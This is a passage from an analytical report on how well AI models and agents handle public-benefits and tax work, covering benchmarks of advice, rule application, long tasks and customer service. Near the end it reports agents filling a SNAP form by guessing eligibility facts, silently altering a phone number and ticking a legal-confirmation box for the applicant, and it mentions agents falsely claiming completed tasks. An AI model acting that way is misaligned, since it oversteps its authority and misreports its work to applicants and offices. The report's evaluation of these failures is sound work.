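In version 1.1, conversation alone adds 24.5 points and search alone adds 4.5. Vals AI concludes that models become more accurate the more they behave like caseworkers and ask good follow-up questions. The benchmark is weaker evidence for this than it appears from these scores, though the conclusion is appealing because a caseworker can't do much with the rules without the facts.

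In version 1 the same twelve models gained under 8 points from conversation and about 7 from search. Since the models hadn't changed, the test must have. Vals AI's descriptions of the two versions list the same number of scenarios, the same simulated client and the same judge, and do not explain the difference. The opening message in version 1.1 may contain less of the client's background, which would hurt models that get only one message and make conversation look more valuable, but this is a guess. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so Claude Opus 4.8's increase with both tools, from 62.1 percent in version 1 to 68.1 percent in version 1.1, is not evidence of progress.

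The gain from conversation may also have little to do with the model's own questions. Vals AI publishes one sample conversation, in which a client asks how long leftover benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The model replies at length without asking anything. The client then sends five groups of follow-up questions, which the model answers at even greater length.

The client's notes for that conversation contain several of the points that a good answer should make, including the rule that Missouri uses and the notice it must give. In some of the follow-ups, the client asks about those points. A real claimant wouldn't have such notes, so part of the gain could come from the client knowing what to ask about. Part could also come from the longer text, which gives the judge more to credit.

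### What models get wrong about SNAP

The model in the Missouri conversation covered three of the five points. It explained that federal law allows two methods of removing old benefits, one based on when the client last used the card and the other on when the state issued the money. It rightly told the client that it could not establish which method Missouri had chosen and that the state keeps its policy memos behind a password, and it recommended planning for the stricter method.

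Vals AI's policy experts saw the same weakness across the benchmark. Models did badly when the answer depended on unpublished state or local office practice, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. They also did poorly on recent changes to immigrant eligibility rules and on questions that combined several rules, such as those on household composition and self-employment income.

The lowest averages were for questions about denials (41.2 percent) and fraud (41.5 percent), but they cover only three and six questions respectively, so they could easily be flukes. There is better evidence of weakness on income, which averaged 54.8 percent over 43 questions, and household composition, which averaged 55.1 percent over 22. Both topics matter in most SNAP cases.

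More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with search than without it.

A score of 70 percent means that the answers covered 70 percent of the experts' points, not that 70 percent of clients got a correct answer, although Vals AI interprets the top score that way in its summary of version 1. Some missing points are serious and others are not. In the Missouri case, the client's notes include a warning against letting a large balance build up, because of the risk of theft, and an answer without that warning could still be right. But an answer that covers six points out of seven may have missed the one that decides whether a family gets food assistance. Vals AI hasn't yet sorted its questions by how much is at stake, but says it aims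 to.

The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with the human experts on 80.6 percent of a sample of 124 points. It rejected 15 points that the experts had accepted and accepted 7 that they had rejected, so the published scores are probably several points too low.

### The October leaderboard

On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 1.1 with 76.93 percent, using both search and conversation. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 74.90 percent. The best of the original twelve models had scored 68.1 percent on the same version. Despite this progress, the leader still leaves out almost a quarter of what the experts wanted.

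Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64 percent, six points below the older Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63 percent, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol and even below GPT-5.5. Vals AI does not explain these drops.

Chance accounts for some of the movement. With 230 questions, a score could easily be two or three points higher or lower on another set of similar questions, so the order of the top two means little. A ten-point drop is too large for chance alone to explain. GPT-6 Sol took about half as long per question as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have searched or checked less. But this can't be the full explanation, because Opus 5.5 took well over twice as long as Opus 5 and still did worse.

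A likelier general reason is that the benchmark rewards particular habits. A model has to draw out the client's circumstances, find the right state's rule, and mention everything on the experts' list. Developers train new models mainly to do other things, such as writing software, and a change that makes a model more concise or more independent could lower its score here. A model used as a judge may also give higher marks to a familiar style. The judge and the two top-scoring models are all from Anthropic, though Vals AI found that judges from three other developers agreed with its experts about as often.

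The leaderboard is also relevant to Colorado's privacy problem. MiMo V2.6 Pro, an open model from Xiaomi, scored 68.94 percent, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. An agency that could afford the hardware could run such a model in its own computing environment, and the model would be far stronger than the one in the Colorado trial.

### Advising and deciding

Public Benefits Bench tests advice to claimants, not decisions on their cases. This is similar to the work of the nonprofit caseworkers described in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), who often help clients navigate a dozen or more programmes. Such an adviser works for the client and can usually take the client's word. An official has to establish facts that two parties may dispute, and either party may benefit from giving a vague answer.

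The simulated client makes the difference larger, because it cooperates so reliably that the test leaves out much of the work of interpreting replies. In Vals AI's checks, GPT-5.5 followed its instructions for playing the client 99.89 percent of the time. But the care worker may not remember when the staffing changed, may misread the question, or may realise halfway through that a different answer would serve her better.

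An adviser can also deal with a missing fact by covering every possibility. The model in the Missouri conversation did this well when it set out what would happen under either method and let the client plan for the worse one. An adviser could tell the care worker that she will probably get benefits if she complained about the staffing and may not if she didn't. But the office has to award or refuse the benefits, so if the decision depends on whether she complained, somebody must ask.

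### Whether a model asks unprompted

An office needs a system that can recognise when a file is incomplete and ask for what is missing, without a hint from a caseworker or client. A system can fail at this by deciding on guesswork or by asking questions whose answers could not change the outcome. Any agent with vague instructions faces the same choice between asking and guessing.

Neither the Colorado trial nor Public Benefits Bench measures this skill directly. In Colorado, caseworkers decided whether to send questions, and the models helped choose and write them. On Public Benefits Bench, a model could score better in conversation because of its own questions or because of the client's. The two conditions without conversation penalise asking, because a model that replies with a sensible question gets no answer and no credit for the points it would have covered afterwards. Models trained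 largely on single exchanges may learn to guess rather than ask for the same reason.

Counting how often a model asks questions would not be enough. The Colorado caseworkers followed up on 87 percent of the claims, so a program that sent questions on every claim would agree with them 87 percent of the time without reading any of the claims. On undisputed layoffs, the same program would send thousands of people unnecessary questions.

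A better test could use decided cases in which the reasons show which fact settled the outcome. Researchers would remove that fact from half of the files and leave the rest complete. They could count how often a model asked for the missing fact, how often it decided without it, and how many needless questions it sent on the complete files. In the care worker's file, they would remove the date when the home cut its night staff. A model would fail if it didn't ask her about that date, even if it asked twelve good questions about the fall.

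## Applying written rules to the facts

Once the payroll records have arrived and the care worker has answered every question, the office has to apply the law to the facts. It finds the rule in force on the relevant date, matches the facts to the rule's conditions, and computes the result.

In her case, the first operation is finding the provision on unsatisfactory working conditions and the rulings that interpret it. The second is deciding whether two staff for 40 residents is worse than standard conditions, and whether staying for six months counts as acquiescence. The third is arithmetic. With invented figures, if the weekly benefit is 60 percent of an average wage of $900 and the office deducts part-time earnings above $100, she gets $540 − $60 = $480 for a week in which she earns $160.

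Computers have done this kind of arithmetic for decades, provided that somebody gives them the right rule and the right numbers. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the first two operations. (Knowing when to depart from a rule for a good reason is a different skill again.)

### Finding the rule in force

Laws change, so the current text is often the wrong one to apply to old facts. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied whether a given company was a small or medium enterprise on a given date, which matters to Korean banks and agencies. The answer depends on a statute, a decree, annexes that list revenue ceilings, and addenda, which are the clauses at the end of an amending law that govern the transition. Korea introduced new size tests in 2015. Under one addendum, a firm that had qualified under the old tests but was too big for the new ones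 kept its status until 31 March 2018. The main text of the statute doesn't mention this.

Bae wrote a program for these rules and compared its answers with the status that listed companies disclosed in their annual reports, covering 10,901 company-years. For 2015 to 2017, including the addendum raised agreement from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent. The revenue ceilings mattered much less, since applying the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years changed only 3.5 percent of the size decisions. An office that kept its amounts up to date but overlooked the transitional clauses would probably make more mistakes than one that applied the clauses but used outdated amounts.

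Language models seem prone to this kind of error. Bae cites a French test in which a standard document-search system never retrieved the correct version of a tax provision, and a Chinese test on almost 52,000 civil judgments in which nine models strongly favoured the newer law.

Bae examined 60 of the cases in which the program and the companies still disagreed, and most of the disagreement seemed to come from missing facts rather than misread law. About a third of the cases pointed to ownership requirements that the program left out, and about a quarter to grace periods that companies had used up before the data began.

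Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* gives a rough ranking of the operations by difficulty. Agents answer research questions on US tax, mostly corporate, and can search for the governing authority. Calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 87.97 percent. The top scores were 81.29 percent for looking up rules and sources and 71.08 percent for disputes and questions of precedence.

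A model can also look up the rule and leave the decision to a person. Nava Labs, which builds tools for American benefits offices, has a chatbot that answers caseworkers' policy questions in plain language and cites its sources. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers*, the chatbot improved decision accuracy by about 40 percent in an evaluation with 125 caseworkers, with larger gains in complex cases and among less experienced staff.

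This is encouraging, and it fits the Colorado researchers' suspicion that new staff have the most to gain. But "about 40 percent" could mean a rise from 50 to 70 percent or from 50 to 90, and the article gives no starting accuracy. It also doesn't report how often the chatbot was wrong or whether caseworkers followed its wrong answers. These omissions matter because a trusted tool can raise average accuracy while still leading people to abandon some correct answers.

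German offices often choose a model for such a chatbot on the basis of press coverage or a preference for domestic suppliers, according to *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. *MÖVE* tested 39 models in German on summarising, answering questions and extracting topics, and also rated them on criteria including invented content, energy use and the openness of the provider. Different models came first on different tasks, and size alone was a poor guide to quality. The benchmark should help an office choose a model for reading and drafting, but it is weak evidence about deciding cases, because none of its three tasks requires a model to apply a rule to one person's facts and reach an outcome.

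### Exceptions to exceptions

Matching facts to conditions gets harder when an exception has an exception of its own. Take an invented building rule. A builder must get a soil test, unless the plot is under 200 square metres, unless the plot used to be industrial land. The second "unless" cancels the first. If B stands for a small plot and C for former industrial land, then:

test required = (not B) or C

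| Small plot (B) | Former industrial land (C) | Correct answer | Reader who stops at the first exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Test | Test |
| No | Yes | Test | Test |
| Yes | No | No test | No test |
| Yes | Yes | Test | No test (wrong) |

A reader who stops at the first exception gets only the last row wrong. Suppose one plot in ten is small, one in twenty is former industrial land, and the two are unrelated. Then one application in 200 belongs in that row, so this reader decides 99.5 percent of applications correctly but gets every small plot on former industrial land wrong. Nobody would find this error from overall accuracy, and a test on 100 ordinary applications might easily contain no such plot.

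The care worker's claim has the same structure, in somewhat simplified form. Bad staffing entitles her to benefits, unless she accepted it by staying on for months. Staying on doesn't count as acceptance if she was complaining the whole time. A caseworker who considers the six months she stayed but not her complaints will refuse her claim.

### Two designs

An office can use a language model for this work in two ways. It can let the model decide each case from the law and the facts, or it can have the model help write the rules as a program, which people check and ordinary software applies. For the soil test, the program is the single line above, and software that runs it can't stop at the first exception.

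The second design is much older than language models. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a programming language in which people write facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) recounts that the program used "negation as failure", meaning that it treated a statement as false if it could not prove it. This suits exceptions, because people normally have no exemption until something establishes one, but it is dangerous when the file is incomplete. If nobody has asked the care worker about complaints, the program will proceed as though she never made any.

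Several governments have since taken up the idea under the name "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began in 2018, and the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala. Catala places each line of code beside the legal text it implements, so lawyers can check one against the other.

Writing these programs by hand is expensive. Direct File, the American tax authority's own filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026, *Law And Order*). The main attraction of having a model draft the code is that it could save money and time.

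Whoever writes the code also has to interpret the law. Bae cites an Australian study in which legally trained coders produced different versions of the Copyright Act unless they first agreed on key terms. A sentence in the Korean addendum is similarly unclear about whether firms that had kept their old status could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018. Bae found no official ruling, but a programmer still has to choose one reading. The two readings gave different results for 189 company-years, and the companies' disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. This supports Bae's reading but doesn't settle the law, since companies can be wrong about their own status. A caseworker with the same doubt could ask a lawyer, but if a programmer has already resolved it in code, the office may never learn that the rule was unclear.

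Some standards can't be written as code. Bae also looked at German hospitals that perform too few of certain operations, where health insurers may have to judge whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about the hospital. Over the four years of decisions Bae studied, the share of sites below the threshold that remained entitled to operate rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program can record the insurers' judgement but can't make it. Colorado's phrase "dissatisfaction with standard working conditions" also requires judgement. Software could combine the finding "acquiesced: no" with the other findings on the care worker's claim, but a person or a model would have to make that finding.

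### The Aethis study

Simpson and colleagues compared the two designs directly. All three work for Aethis, a company that sells the second design, so they have a commercial interest in the first one failing. They wrote 225 test cases under four sets of rules: two requirements for British citizenship, an insurance policy for construction projects, and an imaginary law on certifying spacecraft crews. The models got the text of the rules and a tidy list of facts, so they didn't have to read case documents or gather information.

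The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship requirements. The spacecraft law was harder because of one chain of exceptions. The law requires crew members to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly and wrongly refused the other seven. For example, it turned down a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently because it treated the exemption for veterans as if it depended on age. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven cases ten more times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. Taking the majority answer from several runs, a common safeguard, would not have corrected any of these mistakes.

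The problem did not affect all models equally. GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right in the same month.

Simpson and colleagues then tried a stronger prompt, telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Opus 4.6's wrong refusals fell from seven to four. But it wrongly approved 20 people, including one with 499 flight hours, and its accuracy dropped to 64.7 percent. GPT-5.4 made one mistake with the same prompt. The researchers tested only one such prompt systematically, so another might have worked. Even so, an office that adds a warning to fix a model's errors should retest the cases the model used to get right.

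By April, most of the original failures had gone. With the original prompt and under the same model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the model had changed without announcement. This is the most likely explanation for a jump from 0 out of 70, but a difference in their testing is hard to rule out. They had already corrected one earlier result because of a fault in their test software, and withdrawn another for what was probably a similar reason.

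Aethis's own software got all 225 cases right, but the answer key came from the same formal rules that the software executes. The score is therefore mainly evidence that the software runs its rules correctly. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that whether the rules match the law is a separate question.

Their better evidence comes from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks that they did not design. They used 949 questions from nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each text, and the software applied the rule.

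| System | Correct out of 949 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with Aethis's software | 900 | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.4's score is mostly due to the worked examples in its prompt. With those examples, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions on one task. When the researchers removed them, its accuracy on that task rose from 53.9 to 92.9 percent.

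The advantage over the two Claude models is real but small. It was largest, at about 8 percentage points over Opus 4.7 and 21 over Sonnet 4.6, on three tasks that the researchers chose because the rules had several parts. On the six tasks they picked at random, it was under 2 points for both models and could be due to chance. The software also helped the better model less. On a task about hearsay evidence, it raised Opus 4.7 from 83.0 to 86.2 percent, compared with 76.6 to 90.4 for Sonnet 4.6. For rules as short as these, the case for the second design may weaken as models improve.

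### When a certified system changes

Suppose an office had tested Opus 4.6 in March, decided that 61 out of 68 was good enough with extra checks on veterans, and certified it for use. If Simpson and colleagues are right, that certification would have been out of date within weeks. The change was an improvement, but the office would have had to test again to know that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got two more spacecraft cases wrong in April than in March, which may be chance but is still a concern. OpenAI withdrew the model name GPT-5.3 between the two rounds, so nobody could repeat the test on that model.

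Appeals make the problem more serious. The 59-year-old veteran would lose in March and win in April on identical facts. If she appeals, the office can't reproduce the refusal to explain it. Otherwise, she will probably never hear that someone with the same facts succeeded a month later. At a minimum, the office needs to store the facts it gave the model, the exact instructions and settings, and the full answer.

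The same model can give different results at different settings. In April, Simpson and colleagues added 20 difficult insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, where it answered immediately, and all 20 when set to reason first. A difference of one case is small, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also got that case wrong.

An office could rerun a fixed set of cases every week and compare the answers case by case. If the model starts giving a different answer on an unchanged file, and keeps giving it, somebody should find out why, even if the total score hasn't changed. The total score alone is not enough to go on, because with 200 cases, a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 percent means six mistakes instead of four, which could easily be chance.

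The office could also keep the model from changing by running an open model on its own machines, as Colorado did. The model would then stay the same until the office replaced it, but the office would miss any improvements.

With the second design, the program that applies the rules gives the same answer to the same facts every month, and any change to it is a deliberate, dated edit. An office can also retest or freeze a model, so Simpson and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that models which drift are incompatible with the verification that laws such as the EU's AI Act require. Their own design can still drift, because a language model extracted the facts in the LegalBench test. If that model changes, the care worker's "acquiesced: no" could become "yes", and the software would reach the wrong decision even though it applied the rules correctly.

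### Tax returns

Tax returns are the best test of long calculations because every line has a definite right answer. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the tax software company Column Tax gave models the full details of invented households and asked for their 2024 federal returns. The best model, from mid-2025, got fewer than a third of the returns right.

Han and colleagues tested current models on the same cases in October 2026, using 2025 tax rules. GPT-6 got 38 percent of returns completely right by itself and 66 percent with web search. With search, it got 88.6 percent of individual lines right, but one wrong line makes the whole return wrong, and some lines depend on a chain of calculations 30 steps long.

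They then had models write the tax forms as programs, with one function for each line. They ran each program on a few example returns with known values on every line. Where a value was wrong, the model rewrote the function for that line, and the researchers ran the examples again. They compared this with ordinary debugging, in which the model gets feedback on the program as a whole. For the final test, they used returns that had not been used in the repairs.

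| Model | Answering directly, with web search | First draft of the program | After ordinary debugging | After line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

For most models, repairing the program mattered more than choosing to write one. Opus 5.5's first draft did worse than its direct answers. The line-by-line method proposed by Han and colleagues helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but both Claude models did better with ordinary debugging.

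The two designs may not have been tested on the same cases. Han and colleagues report a test set of 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs. The programs also had the advantage of the worked examples. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points for GPT-6, but they make its exact size uncertain. Code also did better in another field. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which turns regulations into code to check whether companies comply with them, beat competing methods by 3.1 to 12.3 points on a combined measure of accuracy.

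Even with a score of 100 percent, the program may be wrong for some people. The example returns used for repair ran through only 44 percent of its branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at each "if". The final test reached about 73 percent, so more than a quarter of the branches never ran. Those branches probably handle rare exceptions, similar to the small industrial plot in the soil-test table.

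Mistakes in a program also affect many people at once. For the 2024 tax year, GPT-5.5's repaired program got only 35.3 percent of returns right, mainly because of a single error in the line that computes the refund. Every taxpayer who was due a refund got a wrong return. However, such an error is easy to notice, and fixing one function corrects all of those returns.

Human programmers make these mistakes too. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Opus 5.5 with a reference program, using formal proofs to check whether each pair would always give the same result. Seven pairs differed. The model was wrong in six of them, and in the seventh the reference program gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the official instructions had $200,000.

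Tax forms are also about as easy to turn into software as any part of the law. They have line-by-line instructions written for ordinary taxpayers, which is partly why Han and colleagues chose them. The 100 percent result is good evidence that a model can turn clear instructions into a working program, but much weaker evidence that it can apply Colorado's rules on quitting, which depend on a statute, decades of appeal rulings and a judgement about what is standard in a nursing home.

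Both tax tests gave the models all the facts at the start. In another tax test, built by DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, the agent starts with only part of a taxpayer's information and must get the rest by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. The agent also receives a collection of official guidance, an empty workbook and 30 minutes. The laboratory tested nine models and found that filing remains challenging. Under the strictest measure, an agent passes a case only if it correctly completes every field that accountants marked as important, so it can do all its arithmetic correctly and still fail because it never asked whether the taxpayer had a second job.

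## Planning a case and carrying it through

The tax agents had 30 minutes and could question the taxpayer whenever they liked. By contrast, most of the time on the care worker's claim is spent waiting. The office writes to the nursing home, gives it ten days to reply, works on other claims in the meantime, and then has to resume this one where it left off.

### How an agent would run a claim

A language model by itself keeps no memory between sessions. It works from its context, the text it receives in the current session, which has a maximum length. So when an agent handles a claim over several weeks, the harness starts it each time something happens, such as a letter arriving or a deadline passing, and gives it a written record of the case so far. The agent reads the record, revises its plan, acts, checks that the action worked, updates the record, and stops until the next event.

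With invented dates, the care worker's claim might go like this:

| Day | What starts the agent | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim and the employer's first reply | Set three sub-goals: find out why she left, how bad the staffing was, and whether she had accepted it. Write to both parties, with answers due on day 11. |
| 6 | She answers that things had been like this "since March" | Add a question to the plan: did she complain in the six months before she left? Write to her again. |
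| 9 | The employer answers that staffing met all requirements | Treat the question as unanswered and request the payroll records by day 19. |
| 19 | The payroll deadline passes | Check that the request went out, then send one reminder. |
| 23 | The payroll records and copies of her complaints arrive | Decide the claim, send both parties the decision with reasons, start the payment, close the file. |

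This can go wrong in several ways. If the agent's notes from day 1 summarise the claim as "quit because of night work", they leave out the remark about staffing, and later sessions won't see it unless they reopen the form. If the agent sends the reminder on day 19 but doesn't record it, the next session may send it again. The agent may write an excellent decision on day 23 but stop before starting the payment, and the care worker will probably notice the missing payment before the office does. It may also skip the check on day 19 and record that the employer failed to respond, although the request never left the outbox. The office would then decide the claim partly on the lack of a reply to a request it hadn't sent.

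Ordinary software can prevent some of these failures. A calendar can track the deadlines, and a case management system can block a duplicate letter or refuse to close an awarded claim that has no payment attached. Such software can't restore a half sentence that the agent left out of its notes, or detect that the answer on day 6 should have changed the plan. An agent tested without this software may look worse than it would in an office that has it, but the failures the software can't prevent are harder to find.

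### A test with 108 long tasks

OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests a compressed version of this work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks on a computer desktop with 31 imitation websites, including an email service, a bank, and portals for insurance claims and visa applications. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

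In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It must follow a guide, read the right amount from messy receipts, match the receipts to emails and bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to ask. (A simulated user answers, and knows only what the researchers have written down for that task.)

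Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which the researchers apply to the final state of the computer. Programs check most of them, and a language model judges the rest, which make up about 12 percent of the total score. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the two ways of adding up the results. If *s* is the share of the available credit that an agent earned on a task, and there are *N* tasks:

partial score = sum of all *s* ÷ *N*

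full completion = number of tasks with *s* = 1 ÷ *N*

The best system in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.8, which had a partial score of 54.8 percent but fully completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 had a similar partial score, 49.5 percent, but completed 13.0 percent of the tasks. Completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to Opus 4.8's partial score, so the remaining 34.2 points came from the 79.4 percent of tasks it didn't finish. It earned an average of 43 percent of the credit on those tasks.

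Full completion is closer to what matters to an office. Someone who takes over a claim that is 43 percent finished first has to find out which parts are done and whether any of them are wrong. But the measure can be harsh, because an agent that misses one minor checkpoint out of 27 gets the same zero as one that did nothing.

The models did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models in this comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Each group is small because the 108 tasks were divided by length, but the downward trend is clear.

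The agents were mostly competent at clicking, typing and writing code. They failed because they dropped requirements stated at the beginning, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. Every model spent less than 7 percent of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. These weaknesses would probably matter even more in a claim that takes five sessions and involves two parties who write back.

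The evidence on two of them is thinner than on the rest. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and only 6 require it to consult the user. None of the 108 includes a ten-day wait. The researchers also chose tasks for their difficulty, while an undisputed layoff takes far less than 1.6 hours to handle. Over 40 percent of the tasks come from research, education and creative work, such as editing video. So 20.6 percent is not an estimate of the share of office cases an agent could finish.

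### Full completion since June

Newer systems score well above 20.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 leads with 44.33 percent on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score of 41.7 percent. Steel.dev, which collects published results, also lists Simular's agent Sai and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Where the score appears | Full completion | Partial score |
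|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Simular Sai | Steel.dev | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Steel.dev | not listed | 72.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 percent is a partial score, so it should be compared with the June figure of 54.8 percent, not 20.6. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI used a revised set of tasks from August and left out those that need internet access, which leaves 82 tasks according to *RSIAgent*. Other systems with partial scores of about 73 percent fully completed between 28 and 36 percent of their tasks. If Astra is similar, it fully completes about a third, but that is a guess from results on partly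 different tasks.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at the same maximum effort, with 44.33 and 31.43 percent, and doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is the August revision, which corrected faults in the tasks and the grading. Anthropic's own partial score for Opus 5 rose from 70.6 to 75.4 percent when it retested the model on the August tasks with some further fixes. If Snorkel's lower entry is for the June tasks, full completion on the same tasks rose by about 11 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which is still fast progress from one model to the next. The rest of the apparent gain would then have come from the better test.

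The gap between nearly finishing a task and finishing it is even wider in legal work. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 1,235 assignments from a benchmark by the legal software company Harvey AI. Each assignment has a folder of emails and documents, a short request like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a list of expert criteria (the median list has 56). The model met 91 percent of the criteria but met every criterion on only 19 percent of the assignments. Snorkel's benchmark for insurance underwriting resembles official decisions more closely, because the agent has to decide using incomplete evidence from scattered sources. The top score is Grok 4.7's 30.5 percent.

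Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 is less likely than its earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. That helps, but a case system can check the payment records for the payment instead of relying on the agent's account.

### Serving people under a policy

An official often has to refuse the person who is asking. Customer-service benchmarks test this, but OSWorld 2.0 hardly does, since its agents work for a user who wants the task done. In τ-bench, the best-known customer-service benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look up and change records. According to *CAST* (2026), τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, such as cancelling an order or changing a booking. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state.

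*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the successor, τ²-bench. Some of its customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the agent must refuse. It also has telecom tasks in which only the customer can carry out certain steps, so the agent must get the customer to do them in the right order, which is a little like getting a nursing home to send its payroll records.

These benchmarks also introduced a measure of consistency, called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task *k* times out of *k*. If an agent succeeded in *c* out of *n* trials on a task, the estimate is:

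pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* trials from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a success rate of 75 percent on that task, but its pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or only 21 percent.

Consistency matters even to an office that decides each case once. Suppose one agent completes the same 42 percent of tasks every time, and another has a 42 percent chance of completing each task. Their average scores are identical, but the first has a pass^5 (the share of tasks completed in all five attempts) of 42 percent, and the second has about 1 percent. An office could learn which claims the first agent handles well and give it those, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. Anthropic's OSWorld 2.0 scores are averages over five runs, so they don't distinguish between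 these two agents.

The newer versions of τ-bench are harder in ways that matter to a benefits office. *FraudBench* (2026) describes τ-Knowledge, in which a bank's agent must find the relevant policy among roughly 700 internal documents before it acts. Even strong reasoning models have low success rates on it. *FraudBench* adds callers who are trying to cheat, so the correct outcome may be to refuse or to pass the call to a person. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists failures that τ-bench exposes, including wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstandings of what the customer wants.

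However, the tasks are short. *Beyond IVR* (2026) counts an average of fewer than five tool calls per task in τ-bench, while Opus 4.8 made about 480 per task in OSWorld 2.0. High scores on tasks this short would be good evidence that an agent can handle a change of address by chat, but weak evidence that it can manage a disputed claim for a month.

*Beyond IVR* also objects that such benchmarks check whether the agent reached the goal, not whether it followed the required steps. Following the steps matters to companies, and it matters more in government. If an agent awarded the care worker benefits without contacting the nursing home, the award in the database might be correct, but the home could rightly complain that nobody had heard its side. *Beyond IVR* therefore proposes JourneyBench, a benchmark that scores agents on whether they carried out the prescribed sequence of actions.

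### Applying for food assistance

Agents can also work for the applicant. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes an informal test by Propel, a company that makes software for people on benefits. Propel's staff asked two consumer products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to fill in the online application for food assistance in California and Florida for an invented applicant, but not to submit it.

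Both agents found the right website and programme, although neither site uses the words "food stamps" from the request, and both worked out the missing zip code. Claude also looked at the bank statement it was supposed to upload and, as a good caseworker would, pointed out that the balance differed from the one on the form.

The phone number in the request had one digit too many. ChatGPT cut it to ten digits without comment, and Claude noticed the error but then did the same, so the agency would have received a number that might not reach the applicant. When the form asked for facts missing from the request, both agents generally guessed, including on questions that affect eligibility and the benefit amount. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant had no social security number and would provide one later, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both also ticked the box confirming that the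 applicant had read the legal statement, which is a separate problem of agents exceeding their authority.

Neither agent finished the form within an hour without help. Claude couldn't operate a drop-down menu in Florida and froze the page when it tried to get around it with code. ChatGPT kept repeating steps without making progress after misclicks.

Propel calls this an exploratory test, not a reproducible evaluation, and better agents may already handle the drop-down menu. The guessing is more worrying because OSWorld 2.0 found the same fault in different models on different tasks. Guessing also creates work for the office, and a caseworker who would ask about a blank field has no reason to question a plausible answer.

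### When nobody specifies the task

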